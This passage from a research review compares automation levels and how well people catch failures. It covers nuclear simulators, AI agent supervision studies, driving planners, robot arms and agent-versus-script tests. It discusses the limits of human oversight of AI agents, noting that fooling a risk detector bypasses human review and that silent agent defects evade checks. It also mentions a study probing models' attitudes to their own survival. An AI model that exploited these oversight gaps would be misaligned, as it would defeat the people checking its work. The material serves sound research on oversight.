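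The researchers also ranked the conditions, placing one above another only if the difference between them was statistically significant and otherwise treating them as tied. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so a conventional meta-analysis would have had to leave many of them out.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. For every pair of conditions, the researchers ask whether the more automated one had the better result (C pairs), the worse result (D pairs) or a tied result (T pairs). With P pairs in total, the usual formula that allows for tied results is:

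τ = (C − D) / √(P × (P − T))

A tau of +1 means that every step up in automation improved the result, and −1 means that every step made it worse. In the life-support experiment, the three aids make three pairs. After a breakdown, the most automated aid was worse than the other two, which tied. The formula gives (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2), or −0.82, which matches the value in the meta-analysis.

The researchers then averaged the taus across experiments.

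| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +.509 | .0005 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

If we ignore ties, a tau of .509 means the more automated condition did better in about three out of four pairs, and a tau of −.337 means it did worse in about two out of three.

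The benefit in routine operation is well supported, but the evidence on breakdowns is thinner. Only nine experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and five of these clearly showed the predicted loss. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would double the p-value for breakdowns to about .06, just above the usual threshold of .05. Only three of the 18 experiments included experts.

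Ranks also don't show the size of an effect. Suppose a more automated aid saves one minute on each of 1,000 repairs but adds two hours to the recovery from a single breakdown. The aid is worth using if only total time matters, since it saves 880 minutes overall, but not if the crew run out of air during those two hours. Tau would be the same in both cases, so a risk profile also needs the breakdown rate and the harm that a slow recovery does.

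### The boundary between analysing and choosing

The trade-off was much sharper in the six of the 18 experiments where the more automated conditions went from analysing information to choosing an action. In these, the average tau was +.68 for routine work and −.90 after a breakdown. The researchers suggested that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, so they recover badly when the machine has been choosing for them.

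One of the six experiments, which Manzey and colleagues describe, tested pilots with aids for dealing with ice on an aircraft. One aid only identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and the other also recommended what to do. Pilots did better with either aid than without one when it was right, and worse when it was wrong. Wrong information did more harm when the aid also recommended an action.

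However, the −.90 figure rests on very little data. Only two of the six experiments, both by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, measured performance after a breakdown. Their taus were −.82 and −1. The boundary also came from looking for patterns after the results were in. The icing experiment makes the idea more plausible, but it tested wrong advice, not a breakdown.

According to slides from a 2021 National Academies event, automation that supports diagnosis instead of decisions makes failures less harmful but also provides less benefit. This seems right, though incomplete. The meta-analysis found no level of automation that gave the benefit without a drawback, so it does not support the common advice that a medium level is best.

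### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the trade-off on licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews used a computerised system that guided them through a procedure for testing the plant's pressure-relief valves. The experiment had a manual condition and three degrees of automation. In each scenario a relief valve stuck open, and the crews had to notice this and shut another valve to limit the loss of coolant.

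If the trade-off held, more automation would have reduced the crews' workload but made them worse at handling the stuck valve. Jamieson and Skraaning found neither effect. Situation awareness increased with the degree of automation, when under the trade-off it should have decreased.

Jamieson and Skraaning had already made a wider case in their 2018 conference slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. In another nuclear simulator experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on failure performance, awareness or workload. This support is weaker than it looks, because the participants worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures. They were also mostly engineers, although the slides' summary table lists them as licensed operators. Jamieson and Skraaning also went back to four experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis that used realistic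 work settings. Only one had measured performance after a breakdown, and it showed no loss.

The slides also describe a problem with measuring the degree of automation. In a 1998 experiment, plant specialists classified six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from technical records, such as how long the automatic controllers were active and how often operators switched to manual control. Depending on how they combined the records, they could justify almost any classification. The problem is less serious in a laboratory, where researchers set the levels of automation themselves, but anyone ranking deployed systems by autonomy will face it.

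Results from nuclear simulators are mixed. Tao (2021) tested emergency procedures at different levels of automation and found that high automation improved performance and reduced workload but lowered situation awareness.

Wickens and colleagues made five objections to the 2020 experiment:

- The valve failed, but the computerised procedure system kept working. The trade-off concerns what happens when the automation itself fails, and a working aid may well help people deal with a broken valve.
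- The awareness measure asked operators which plant parameters mattered. An operator can know that the state of a valve is important without knowing whether it is open.
- The operators' own ratings supported the trade-off, because they reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
- Only eight crews took part, which may be too few to detect a real difference.
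- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

The objection about the number of crews is serious. In a simple comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between crews. A smaller effect could easily be missed and still matter in a power plant. Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more scenarios and again found no effect on response time or task performance. They calculated that this raised the statistical power to 94 per cent, although that figure depends on the assumed effect size.

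Later critics pointed out that every scenario included a stuck valve, so a crew that had seen one would probably expect another. They also objected that operators answered the awareness questions at the end, when they might already have worked out what had happened. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they had randomised the order of the conditions, and that crews varied a lot in whether and when they found the solution, even in later scenarios. This makes it less likely that the crews had just learned the answer, but with eight crews, randomising the order does not guarantee that practice affected every condition equally.

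The two sides also disagree about what would refute the trade-off. Its defenders treat it as a claim that recovery becomes more likely to go wrong, so a few experiments without the effect do not disprove it. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as a general prediction that ought to appear in realistic work. Designers can't do much with the defenders' version unless they know how much more likely failure becomes, and for whom.

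The best-supported laboratory finding is that automation helps with routine work. People with little experience who have let the machine choose the action are likely to perform worse after it breaks down, but nobody knows how much worse in general. The nuclear experiment gives good reason to doubt that this loss appears everywhere. However, its aid never failed, so it doesn't show that expert crews recover well when their automation fails.

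### What counts as an automation failure

Skraaning and Jamieson answered the objection about the valve in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argue that definitions of automation failure can be too narrow or too broad, and use three aviation events to challenge narrow definitions. They also classify failures. In an elementary failure, the automation itself breaks or has a programming error. In a systemic failure, a problem in connected parts makes the automation fail, as when a bad sensor gives it false data. In a breakdown of human-automation interaction, the design misleads or confuses the person, for example through a hidden operating mode.

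If dirt on the warehouse cart's laser scanner makes a blocked aisle look clear, the cart can hit a shelf even though its software does exactly what the engineers wrote. Under a narrow definition the automation has not failed, but the supervisor would say it has. At least one critic of the nuclear experiment agreed with Skraaning and Jamieson that the valve failure was representative of many failures operators face.

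Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wants a still broader view that covers several people and several machines working together. Going further risks treating every bad outcome as an automation failure, which would make the trade-off untestable. For a risk profile, it would be more useful to count all these failures but report them separately. An automated procedure system may help a crew deal with a broken valve but hurt them when it skips a step, and averaging the two results would hide both effects.

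Existing experiments cover only some of these failures. One review of studies of driving automation found only two that tested systemic failures. Experiments also tend to put several failures into one session. People often miss the first failure and get better at spotting later ones, so averages across a session probably overstate how well people supervise systems that fail once a year.

### People supervising AI agents

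Software agents can fail without stopping, for example by sending a fluent message to the wrong person or writing code that runs but leaves a security hole. Their supervisors are then more like the students who received a wrong diagnosis than those whose aid stopped working. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of people who supervise agents that operate computers, starts from the premise that human involvement helps only if people can find and react to unwanted behaviour.

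AI assistants may also move from analysing to choosing without anyone intending it. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that tools meant to support a decision often end up automating it, so the person becomes a passive supervisor and may think and learn less. For example, a doctor might ask a chatbot for help with a diagnosis and receive a full treatment plan.

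*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three autonomy levels with 450 people. Each participant used an agent that took part in a group chat on their behalf, either a weekly work meeting or a family discussion of travel plans. Beforehand, participants gave real personal information, including things they did not want the others in the chat to know.

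One group of participants approved or edited every message before the agent sent it. In the second group, the agent asked for approval only when a separate model detected possibly sensitive information, which Zhang and colleagues call "risk-contingent autonomy". In the third, the agent sent everything and the participants could only watch. Zhang and colleagues also varied how much personal information the agent could use, which gave nine combinations with about 50 people in each.

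People with risk-contingent agents identified privacy leaks better than people who approved every message. They also felt more in control, even though they made fewer decisions. Approving every message may have worn down the other group's attention, as hundreds of reasonable requests might do to the cart's supervisor. A request from a risk-contingent agent may also have served as a warning, because the agent asked only when something looked sensitive.

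This result goes against a simple reading of the routine-failure trade-off, because the group with the middle level of autonomy did better than the group with the lowest. It also undermines scoring formulas that treat approval of every action as the safest arrangement. However, each participant spent 12 to 15 minutes on the whole study, and checking for secrets they had just written down themselves is much easier than, for example, an accountant's job of spotting a false invoice.

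Selective approval also depends on the detector that chooses which messages people review. In a hypothetical example, people catch 50 per cent of leaks when they review every message, but 80 per cent of the leaks they see when they review only messages flagged as suspicious. If the detector flags 90 per cent of leaks, people catch 72 per cent overall. If it flags only 60 per cent, they catch 48 per cent, slightly fewer than when they review everything. With these figures, selective approval catches more leaks only if the detector flags more than 62.5 per cent of them. An attacker who can fool the detector also avoids human review.

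Zhang and colleagues also found that people trusted the risk-contingent agent more, but greater trust does not show that they supervised it better. The National Academies slides warn against using trust as a proxy for how much people depend on automation, because people will use automation they distrust when they are busy and ignore automation they trust when they enjoy the work.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examines why people miss an AI agent's errors even when they check its work. In the study, 36 participants supervised agents on coding tasks. They ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and some misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A visible failure could make them look more closely, but the effect did not always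 last.

The participants were active and still missed the defects, which suggests a weakness in the usual explanation for poor supervision. A dashboard that records whether someone opened a file or ran a test would have counted them as attentive. However, the comparison is between tasks, not autonomy levels, so it cannot show whether participants would have caught more defects with a less autonomous agent.

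*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports a similar limit in longer work, though it does not compare autonomy levels. In three experiments, a person worked with a lead agent and several sub-agents. The person caught 12 per cent of the sub-agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26 per cent in the third. The lead agent introduced 45 to 61 per cent of all errors and caught 41 to 48 per cent, including many of its own.

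These figures exclude errors that nobody found, so the person's real detection rate may be lower. The agents were also checking the work, so a low share for the person could mean that the agents found the errors first. The agents often diagnosed problems through code and logs, while the person was useful for checking whether the results made physical and scientific sense. Removing the person would therefore eliminate a different kind of check, even if the number of corrections fell only slightly.

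*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, describes how autonomy can make these failures worse. When an agent keeps working without user input, people have fewer chances to step in before its actions take effect. In one example, the coding tool Lovable wrote a login check that let in the people it was supposed to block. Nobody noticed, and the faulty check went into more than 170 apps.

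The older pattern probably holds in part for learned systems. People still rely too much on a machine that is usually right, and greater autonomy still leaves them less time to stop an error. But there is no good evidence yet that people get steadily worse at detecting an agent's errors with each step up in autonomy, and in the one direct test covered here they did not. The meta-analysis's breakdown figure is a poor estimate for these systems because it measures how well people take over after the automation has visibly stopped.

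The results on wrong advice are a better guide. In the life-support experiment, people accepted wrong diagnoses even from the least automated aid, which left every action to them. Making a coding agent ask permission more often may therefore help a company little if employees rely on the agent's own summary when they approve. Requiring a test that the agent did not write is more likely to expose a silent defect, if someone knows what the test should look for.

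## Experiments that vary the technology and keep the task

These experiments give different systems the same task, so that differences in the results come from how people built the systems. A test that a coding agent did not write is useful only if it does not repeat the agent's mistake. Engineers of rule-based systems ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they had separate teams write the same program to make software safer.

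### Separately written programs that fail together

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification. A computer runs every version on each input, and a voting program takes the majority answer. The benefit depends on the versions failing independently. If they do, and each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, two or more should fail on the same input about three times in a million.

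*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They used the same specification but worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

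Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. At these failure rates, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times if their failures had been independent, but this happened 1,255 times. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together, so a shared teacher cannot explain the result.

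About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the same one of these two cases. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

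Faults like these make rule-based programs fail systematically. A program with the missing case gives the wrong answer whenever the points fall that way, so its failure rate depends on how often such points occur. An identical backup would fail at the same moment. A backup with different code offers limited protection. Two of the programs with the missing case failed 231 and 37 times, and the first failed on every input that the second failed on.

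Such failures are also usually repeatable, which helps engineers find their causes. Knight and Leveson located and corrected all 45 faults. One exception to repeatability came from a program that did not set a value on one path through the code and returned whatever was in the computer's memory, which was sometimes acceptable and sometimes not.

This experiment compares rule-based programs only with one another, so it cannot show that learned models behave differently. It identifies a failure mode, the shared design error, and shows that assuming programs fail independently can make joint failures look ten times rarer than they are. A learned model that has stopped learning can also repeat its error on an identical input, but usually nobody can point to the line of code that caused it.

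The results are also limited because the programs had at most 1,004 lines and were written by students. Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure even when the programs gave different wrong answers, although a voting program might have noticed the disagreement. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of making inaccurate statements. Butler and Finelli argued more generally, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can establish that versions fail independently at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

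### Driving by rules and driving by imitation

The nuPlan simulator, which draws on 1,300 hours of recorded driving, tests rule-based and learned planners on the same task. A planner is the part of a self-driving car that chooses its path and speed. The simulator gives every planner a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users, so differences in perception cannot affect the result.

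In an open-loop test, the simulator replays a recording and compares the planner's proposed path with the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the planner controls the simulated car, so an early mistake changes the situations the planner faces next. The closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, comfort, speed and time to collision. Causing a collision or leaving the road usually reduces the score for that scenario to zero.

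Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners on Val14, a set of 1,118 scenarios. The simplest rule-based planner was the Intelligent Driver Model, which was over twenty years old. It follows the centre of the lane and sets its acceleration with one formula:

dv/dt = a × (1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* its target gap. Engineers choose the maximum acceleration a and the exponent δ. On an empty road the car speeds up until it reaches v₀, and it brakes when the gap shrinks below s*.

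This formula scored 77 when the surrounding cars reacted to the planner. Three learned planners from earlier research scored 50, 55 and 72. Dauner and colleagues also built PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that scored 92. It combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane, simulates all fifteen options and picks the best.

The order reversed in the open-loop test. A small learned planner scored 86 and the formula 38, because the learned planner predicted the human driver's path much better. When it controlled the car, its small errors added up until the car veered off the road, and its score fell to 54. This is a form of distribution shift, because the recordings contain few examples of recovering from a bad position, which human drivers seldom get into. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports a similar gap in the nuPlan developers' public contest, where most entries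 did well in the open-loop test and much worse in the closed-loop ones.

A lane-following rule steers back towards a line on the map after each error, so gradual drift is not one of its failure modes. The size of the gap in scores is less certain, because PDM-Closed chooses its path with a function that closely resembles the benchmark's scoring. The surrounding cars also follow the Intelligent Driver Model, so the test measures how well a planner drives among cars that obey a simple rule.

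*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rule-based cars with learned ones that imitate human traffic. A car controlled by the same learned planner collided with others at a rate of 1.45 per cent in the new traffic, compared with 2.33 per cent among the rule-based cars. Peng and colleagues conclude that their version of the test brings out the strengths of learned planners in complex traffic.

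### Rare situations that defeat each kind

Val14 contains mostly ordinary driving. Researchers have since built harder tests, including interPlan, which adds obstacles, traffic and new destinations to nuPlan scenarios. The table gives closed-loop scores with reacting traffic. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) reports the Val14 scores and most of the interPlan scores. The RAD and LAD scores are from *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026), and the work-zone scores are from *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026).

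| Planner | How it works | Val14 | interPlan | Work zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 77 | 31 | – |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 41 | 54 |
| RAD | Rules, plus typical paths from recorded driving | – | 72 | – |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned from recordings | 82 | 25 | 31 |
| FlowDrive | Learned from recordings | 85 | 37 | – |
| LAD | Learned, with a small language model | – | 40 | – |
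| GIGAFLOW | Learned by practising in simulation | 94 | – | – |

GIGAFLOW's score suggests that learned planners need not lose to rule-based ones in a closed loop. GIGAFLOW learned by driving among copies of itself, so its training included the results of its own errors. The drift that Dauner and colleagues saw may therefore come from imitation learning rather than learning in general.

The rule-based planners have a different weakness. PDM-Closed picks its route once, at the start, and cannot change lanes, so a car that blocks its lane can hold it up for the rest of the test. RAD uses much of the same scoring but searches for a route at every step, considers the neighbouring lanes, including those for oncoming traffic, and relaxes some road rules when the way is blocked. These changes help explain why RAD scores 72 on interPlan, compared with 41 for PDM-Closed. A missing manoeuvre is a kind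 of specification error, and engineers could correct it because they knew what was missing.

Another set of scenarios, Test14-hard, consists of cases selected because PDM-Closed did badly on them. *RAD-LAD* argues that many of these cases were hard only because PDM-Closed could not change lanes. RAD scored 80.5 on this set and the learned LAD scored 70.8. Selecting tests by one system's failures can make that system's weaknesses look like problems that are hard for every system.

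Le Large and colleagues broke the interPlan results down by situation. They compared PDM-Closed with FlowDrive*, a version of FlowDrive with some added rules, and gave both the same collision check.

| Situation (10 scenarios each) | PDM-Closed | FlowDrive* |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking a parked vehicle | 9 | 27 |
| Pedestrian crossing unexpectedly | 54 | 78 |
| Squeezing past a parked vehicle | 74 | 82 |
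| Light traffic | 62 | 68 |
| Medium traffic | 61 | 41 |
| Heavy traffic | 62 | 39 |
| Construction zone | 18 | 18 |
| Avoiding crashed cars | 0 | 0 |

The learned planner did better around stationary obstacles and pedestrians, the rule-based one did better in denser traffic, and neither could get past crashed cars. With only ten scenarios per row, one or two results can change a score a lot, but the results suggest that the planners differ in where they fail, not just in how often.

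The work-zone test, *Dash2Sim*, is larger. It turned dashcam videos from 17 US cities into 2,201 simulated scenes, using only those in which replaying the human's drive scored above 90. The learned planners had trained on ordinary nuPlan driving. The rule-based PDM-Closed fell from 93 on Val14 to 57 in the work zones, while the learned Diffusion Planner fell further, from 90 to 31. These scores are for traffic that replays its recorded path, and the work-zone scores count every mapped lane as drivable. Errors in the reconstructed scenes may account for some of both losses.

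The work zones also show that a score describes a failure poorly. With reacting traffic, Diffusion Planner had a collision rate of 39.1 per cent. PlanTF, another learned planner, had a rate of 4.3 per cent but scored only 18 because it made little progress. PDM-Closed was very cautious and had the lowest rate of the three, 1.8 per cent. All the planners often failed to make the lane changes that the cones required. An owner would probably prefer a stuck car to one that hits things, although a car stuck in a live lane is also dangerous.

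In all of these tests, the planners are given the exact position of every object. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) instead gave both kinds of planner the imperfect output of a learned perception system. Look started with UniAD, a driving model that learned both to perceive and to plan, kept its perception unchanged, and replaced its planner with sixteen combinations of standard textbook methods. Look then ran them in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images.

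Nine of the sixteen scored higher than UniAD's own planner, and seven scored lower. The best one raised the average score from 32.0 to 41.8, gaining about 19 points when a stationary car was in the way and 18 when a car was coming towards it. UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner hit it in 13. The textbook planner did not improve the score against cars that deliberately steered into it, because it relied on forecasts that did not account for such behaviour. In several of the worst cases, UniAD's planner had already driven past by the time the other car arrived, but the slower textbook planner had not.

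Both planners used the same perception, so Look could trace some crashes to the planner. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs, and the textbook planner finished the route in 31 of these. In another 131, both planners hit a car, so the cause is unclear. Better perception might have prevented some of these crashes, or the situation may have been too hard for either planner.

Slow driving does not seem to explain the textbook planner's win. It did start more slowly, but its gain was largest in the scenarios where the two drove at nearly the same speed. A bigger reservation is that HUGSIM does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane. On nuPlan, which does, the same textbook planner scored 84.0 on Val14, well below PDM-Closed. Look's results indicate that the two fail in different ways as well as at different rates. The textbook planner left the route more often in turns, because the perception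 system's road outlines often missed the branch the planner had to take.

### Robot arms in slightly changed conditions

A vision-language-action model is trained to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Several newer benchmarks change the lighting, camera position, instruction wording or other details of such tasks, and test models that were not trained on the changes.

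| Benchmark | Model | Success before the changes | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboSeed* | ABot-M0 | 96.75% | About 80% |
| *LIBERO-MOR* | CogACT | 94.00% | 58.33% |
| *LIBERO-MOR* | AVA-VLA | 95.00% | 49.67% |
| *LIBERO-Plus* | Several models, in the worst cases | 95% | Below 30% |

Scores measured after the changes depend on which changes the researchers chose and how large they were, so they cannot be used to rank models across benchmarks. Within *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), though, all models faced the same changes. AVA-VLA was slightly better than CogACT before the changes and clearly worse after them, so a buyer who compared only the standard scores would have picked the more fragile model. The models in that benchmark kept between 50 and 65 per cent of their original success.

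*RoboSeed* (2026) breaks the loss down by type of change. Success was still 95 per cent with new lighting and 94 per cent with new background textures. It fell to 84 per cent with reworded instructions, 79 per cent with a different layout of objects, 66 per cent with a moved camera and 61 per cent when the arm started from a different position. These results give little support to the guess that the warehouse cart's camera model would miss more people under new lights, but moving the cart's cameras might matter a great deal. The categories differ in difficulty, so larger changes in lighting could alter the order.

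In *LIBERO-MOR*, blocking part of the view reduced success the most, leaving models with an average of only a third of their original success rate. A delay between the model's command and the arm's movement reduced success by more than half, and an extra object on the table reduced it by about a fifth. The effect of motion blur varied widely between models, with one keeping 69 per cent of its original success rate and another keeping 2 per cent.

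Studies disagree about how much the wording of an instruction affects a model's performance. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that rewording made little difference, and that in further tests models tended to ignore the instructions completely. *RobustVLA* (2025) reports that baseline models were highly sensitive to wording, and could fail when "put the cup next to the plate" became "gently place the cup by the side of the dish". Both findings could be right about different models. In *LIBERO-MOR*, misleading instructions left one model with 72 per cent of its original success and another with less than 1 per cent.

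*Colosseum V2* (Morgan et al., 2026) describes a test that could help settle this. It replaces the robot arm's instruction with a paraphrase, an instruction for another task, random words or nothing. If the arm still does the original task when told to do something else, it was not using the words. This failure differs from dropping a cup because the arm does the wrong task well. Nobody would notice it in a kitchen where only one task makes sense.

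Apart from that, these experiments only show how the failure rate of learned models rises under distribution shift. None of them tests a rule-based arm under the same changes. An arm that moves between fixed coordinates would probably be unaffected by new lighting but miss every object that someone had moved by a few centimetres. A delay in its motors would also cause it problems. Running such an arm through *LIBERO-MOR* or *LIBERO-Plus* would be an easy way to find out whether learned and rule-based arms fail under different changes, as the driving planners fail in different traffic.

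### A script and an agent fetching the same medical reports

Office software allows a cleaner comparison, because a script and a software agent can log in to the same website and do the same work. For *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026), Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues built one of each for a breast specialist in Brazil. Both programs had to download her patients' mammography and ultrasound reports from a laboratory's web portal and leave everything else, including surgical letters with similar titles.

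Schulz and colleagues ran a script and an agent on the same 69 patients, twice each, a week apart. The script clicked through a portal in a fixed order, while the agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small language model, to decide what to click. Both used the same written rules to select reports by date and keyword.

| Result over both rounds | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports downloaded, out of 142 | 142 | 137 |
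| Files downloaded that should not have been | 5 | 11 |
| Accuracy over all decisions | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Average time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second. The published changes in accuracy and precision imply that it made twelve errors in the first round and four in the second, while the script made two in one round and three in the other. The agent nearly matched the script in its better round, but the doctor could not have known in advance how well it would do in a given round.

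The errors also had different explanations. The script sometimes saved the wrong part of the page or tried to read a part that was still loading. Schulz and colleagues found this in its logs, corrected it, and saw no more such failures. They could not explain why the agent missed five reports one week and found them the next, and they suggest that its wrong downloads may come from randomness in a language model's decisions. Errors that come and go are a different failure mode from a bug in one place, although two rounds with one model are weak evidence for how agents in general behave.

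The remedies differ too. Running the script a second time would mostly repeat its bug. Running the agent twice and keeping everything that either run found would have recovered all five missing reports, but it would have doubled the cost and kept the wrong files from both runs. This remedy works only if the agent's misses are largely independent between runs, and the failures of Knight and Leveson's programs were not independent. The agent could, for example, miss a report with an unusual title every time.

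The study favours the script in one respect. The portal's layout did not change, so the tests did not measure the agent's main expected advantage, which is that it can keep working when a button moves. A script that looks for the old button may fail on every patient until someone repairs it. That failure would be easy to notice, unlike one missing mammogram in a folder of 71 reports.

Schulz and colleagues also report that both systems downloaded every expected report for all registered patients. This conflicts with the five reports that the agent missed in the first round, so the counts of individual reports are more reliable. The researchers mention that a different language model might produce other results. That could change the agent's error rate without necessarily making its errors repeatable.

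### Rules that bound a learned model

Many of the best driving planners are hybrids, in which a learned model proposes paths and written rules check, adjust or choose among them. Adding rules raised Diffusion Planner's score on Val14 from 82 to 93 and FlowDrive's from 85 to 93. In the work zones, the learned planner Pluto scored 40 alone and 60 with rules, and its collision rate fell from 6.8 to 1.6 per cent.

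Le Large and colleagues' Mosaic helps separate the sources of such gains. At every step, FlowDrive* and PDM-Closed each propose a path. A rule-based verifier projects all other road users forward at their present speed and direction, and rejects any path on which the car would cause a collision within two seconds. Another rule scores the remaining paths and picks the better one. If the verifier rejects both, the car brakes hard in a straight line.

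Mosaic caused 40 collisions in the 1,118 scenarios of Val14 without the verifier and 16 with it. The two planners did about as well alone with the same verifier, causing 15 and 17 collisions, so combining them gave no extra protection against crashes. It did improve the driving. Mosaic scored 94.2, compared with 93.4 and 92.4 for the planners alone, and scored zero in 17 scenarios, compared with 23 and 28.

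The two planners tend to fail at the same moments, which makes each a weaker backup for the other. The verifier rejected PDM-Closed's path in 0.45 per cent of steps and FlowDrive*'s in 0.37 per cent. If these failures were independent, it would have rejected both in about 3 of the 166,806 steps, but it rejected both in 197 steps. Knight and Leveson found the same pattern, although the two planners here use different technologies. The likely reason is that some situations are hard for any planner, such as a car turning across the vehicle's path at the last moment. Mixing technologies gives some protection, since the other planner usually had an acceptable path when one failed, but much less than multiplying the two rates suggests.

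The verifier can also fail. Le Large and colleagues attributed ten of the 16 remaining collisions to faults in the benchmark, such as scenarios that start just before an unavoidable crash, and two to the way the benchmark assigns blame. They attributed the other four to noisy perception data and the verifier's assumption that other road users keep their speed and direction. Look's textbook planner had a related weakness against cars that steered into it. A rule that relies on a wrong forecast can approve a dangerous path, whether the path comes from a learned model or a hand-written planner.

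Hybrids can lose some of the learned model's ability. Mosaic did worse than the better of its two planners in four of the fourteen types of scenario, by up to 2.4 points, because it sometimes switched to the weaker proposal. In construction zones it scored 18, the same as either planner alone, since choosing between two unsuitable paths doesn't produce a good one. The collision figures count only collisions that the planner causes, so they might leave out cases where the car brakes hard and another vehicle hits it from behind.

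Sometimes most of a combined system's performance comes from its rules. On interPlan, the rule-based RAD scored 72 alone, and LAD, which uses a language model, scored 40. Together they scored 74, so the language model added only two points to the average, although it can explain its choices in words.

The agent that fetched medical reports was also a hybrid, because written rules selected the reports and saved the files. Those rules could reject a file, but they could not make the agent open a report it had skipped. A separate script could catch some omissions by comparing the number of reports on the portal with the number of downloads. However, it would need a rule for deciding which entries to count, and the titles on this portal were too inconsistent for a simple rule.

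## Tests of how errors change as models become more capable

The agent that fetched medical reports missed five files one week and none the next. Schulz and colleagues noted that another language model might have produced different results. Replacing the model while keeping the task and the surrounding software the same shows how capability affects failures. A stronger model usually fails less often, but its remaining failures may be of a different kind, which a supervisor used to catching the earlier kind may miss.

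Sohl-Dickstein (2023) thinks a very capable AI might be a "hot mess", meaning that it would be clever but often inconsistent and self-defeating, as people are. He contrasts this with the common fear that such an AI would pursue a wrong goal very consistently.

### Consistent errors and erratic errors

Statisticians split the error of anything that gives varying answers into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

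Bias is the gap between the average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their average. Suppose the warehouse cart should stop 100 cm from a person, and engineers test each of four models many times on the same approach.

| Where the cart stops | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always at 80 cm | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0% |
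| At 80 or 120 cm, equally often | 0 | 400 | 400 | 100% |
| At 75 or 85 cm, equally often | 400 | 25 | 425 | 6% |
| At 94 or 102 cm, equally often | 4 | 16 | 20 | 80% |

The carts in the top two rows have the same total error but need different fixes. Adding 20 cm to every stop corrects the cart that always stops at 80 cm. It doesn't help the cart that alternates between 80 and 120 cm, but averaging several of its model's estimates before braking would.

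Bias can come from faulty perception as well as from a wrong goal. A cart may stop too close every time because its cameras misjudge distance or because training rewarded it for saving time, and the measured errors are the same in both cases.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split to study how language models fail as they become more capable. They usually ran each model on each question at least 30 times. They call the share of the error due to variance "error-incoherence". The models were Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about an AI's attitudes to matters such as its own survival.

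Multiple-choice answers have no distance in centimetres, so Hägele and colleagues compared probabilities:

E[CE(y, f)] = KL(y ‖ f̄) + E[KL(f̄ ‖ f)]

Here y puts all the probability on the correct answer, f is the set of probabilities the model gives on one attempt, and f̄ is the average of f over attempts, taken on the logarithms of the probabilities. CE (cross-entropy) measures the error, and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The two terms on the right are the bias and the variance.

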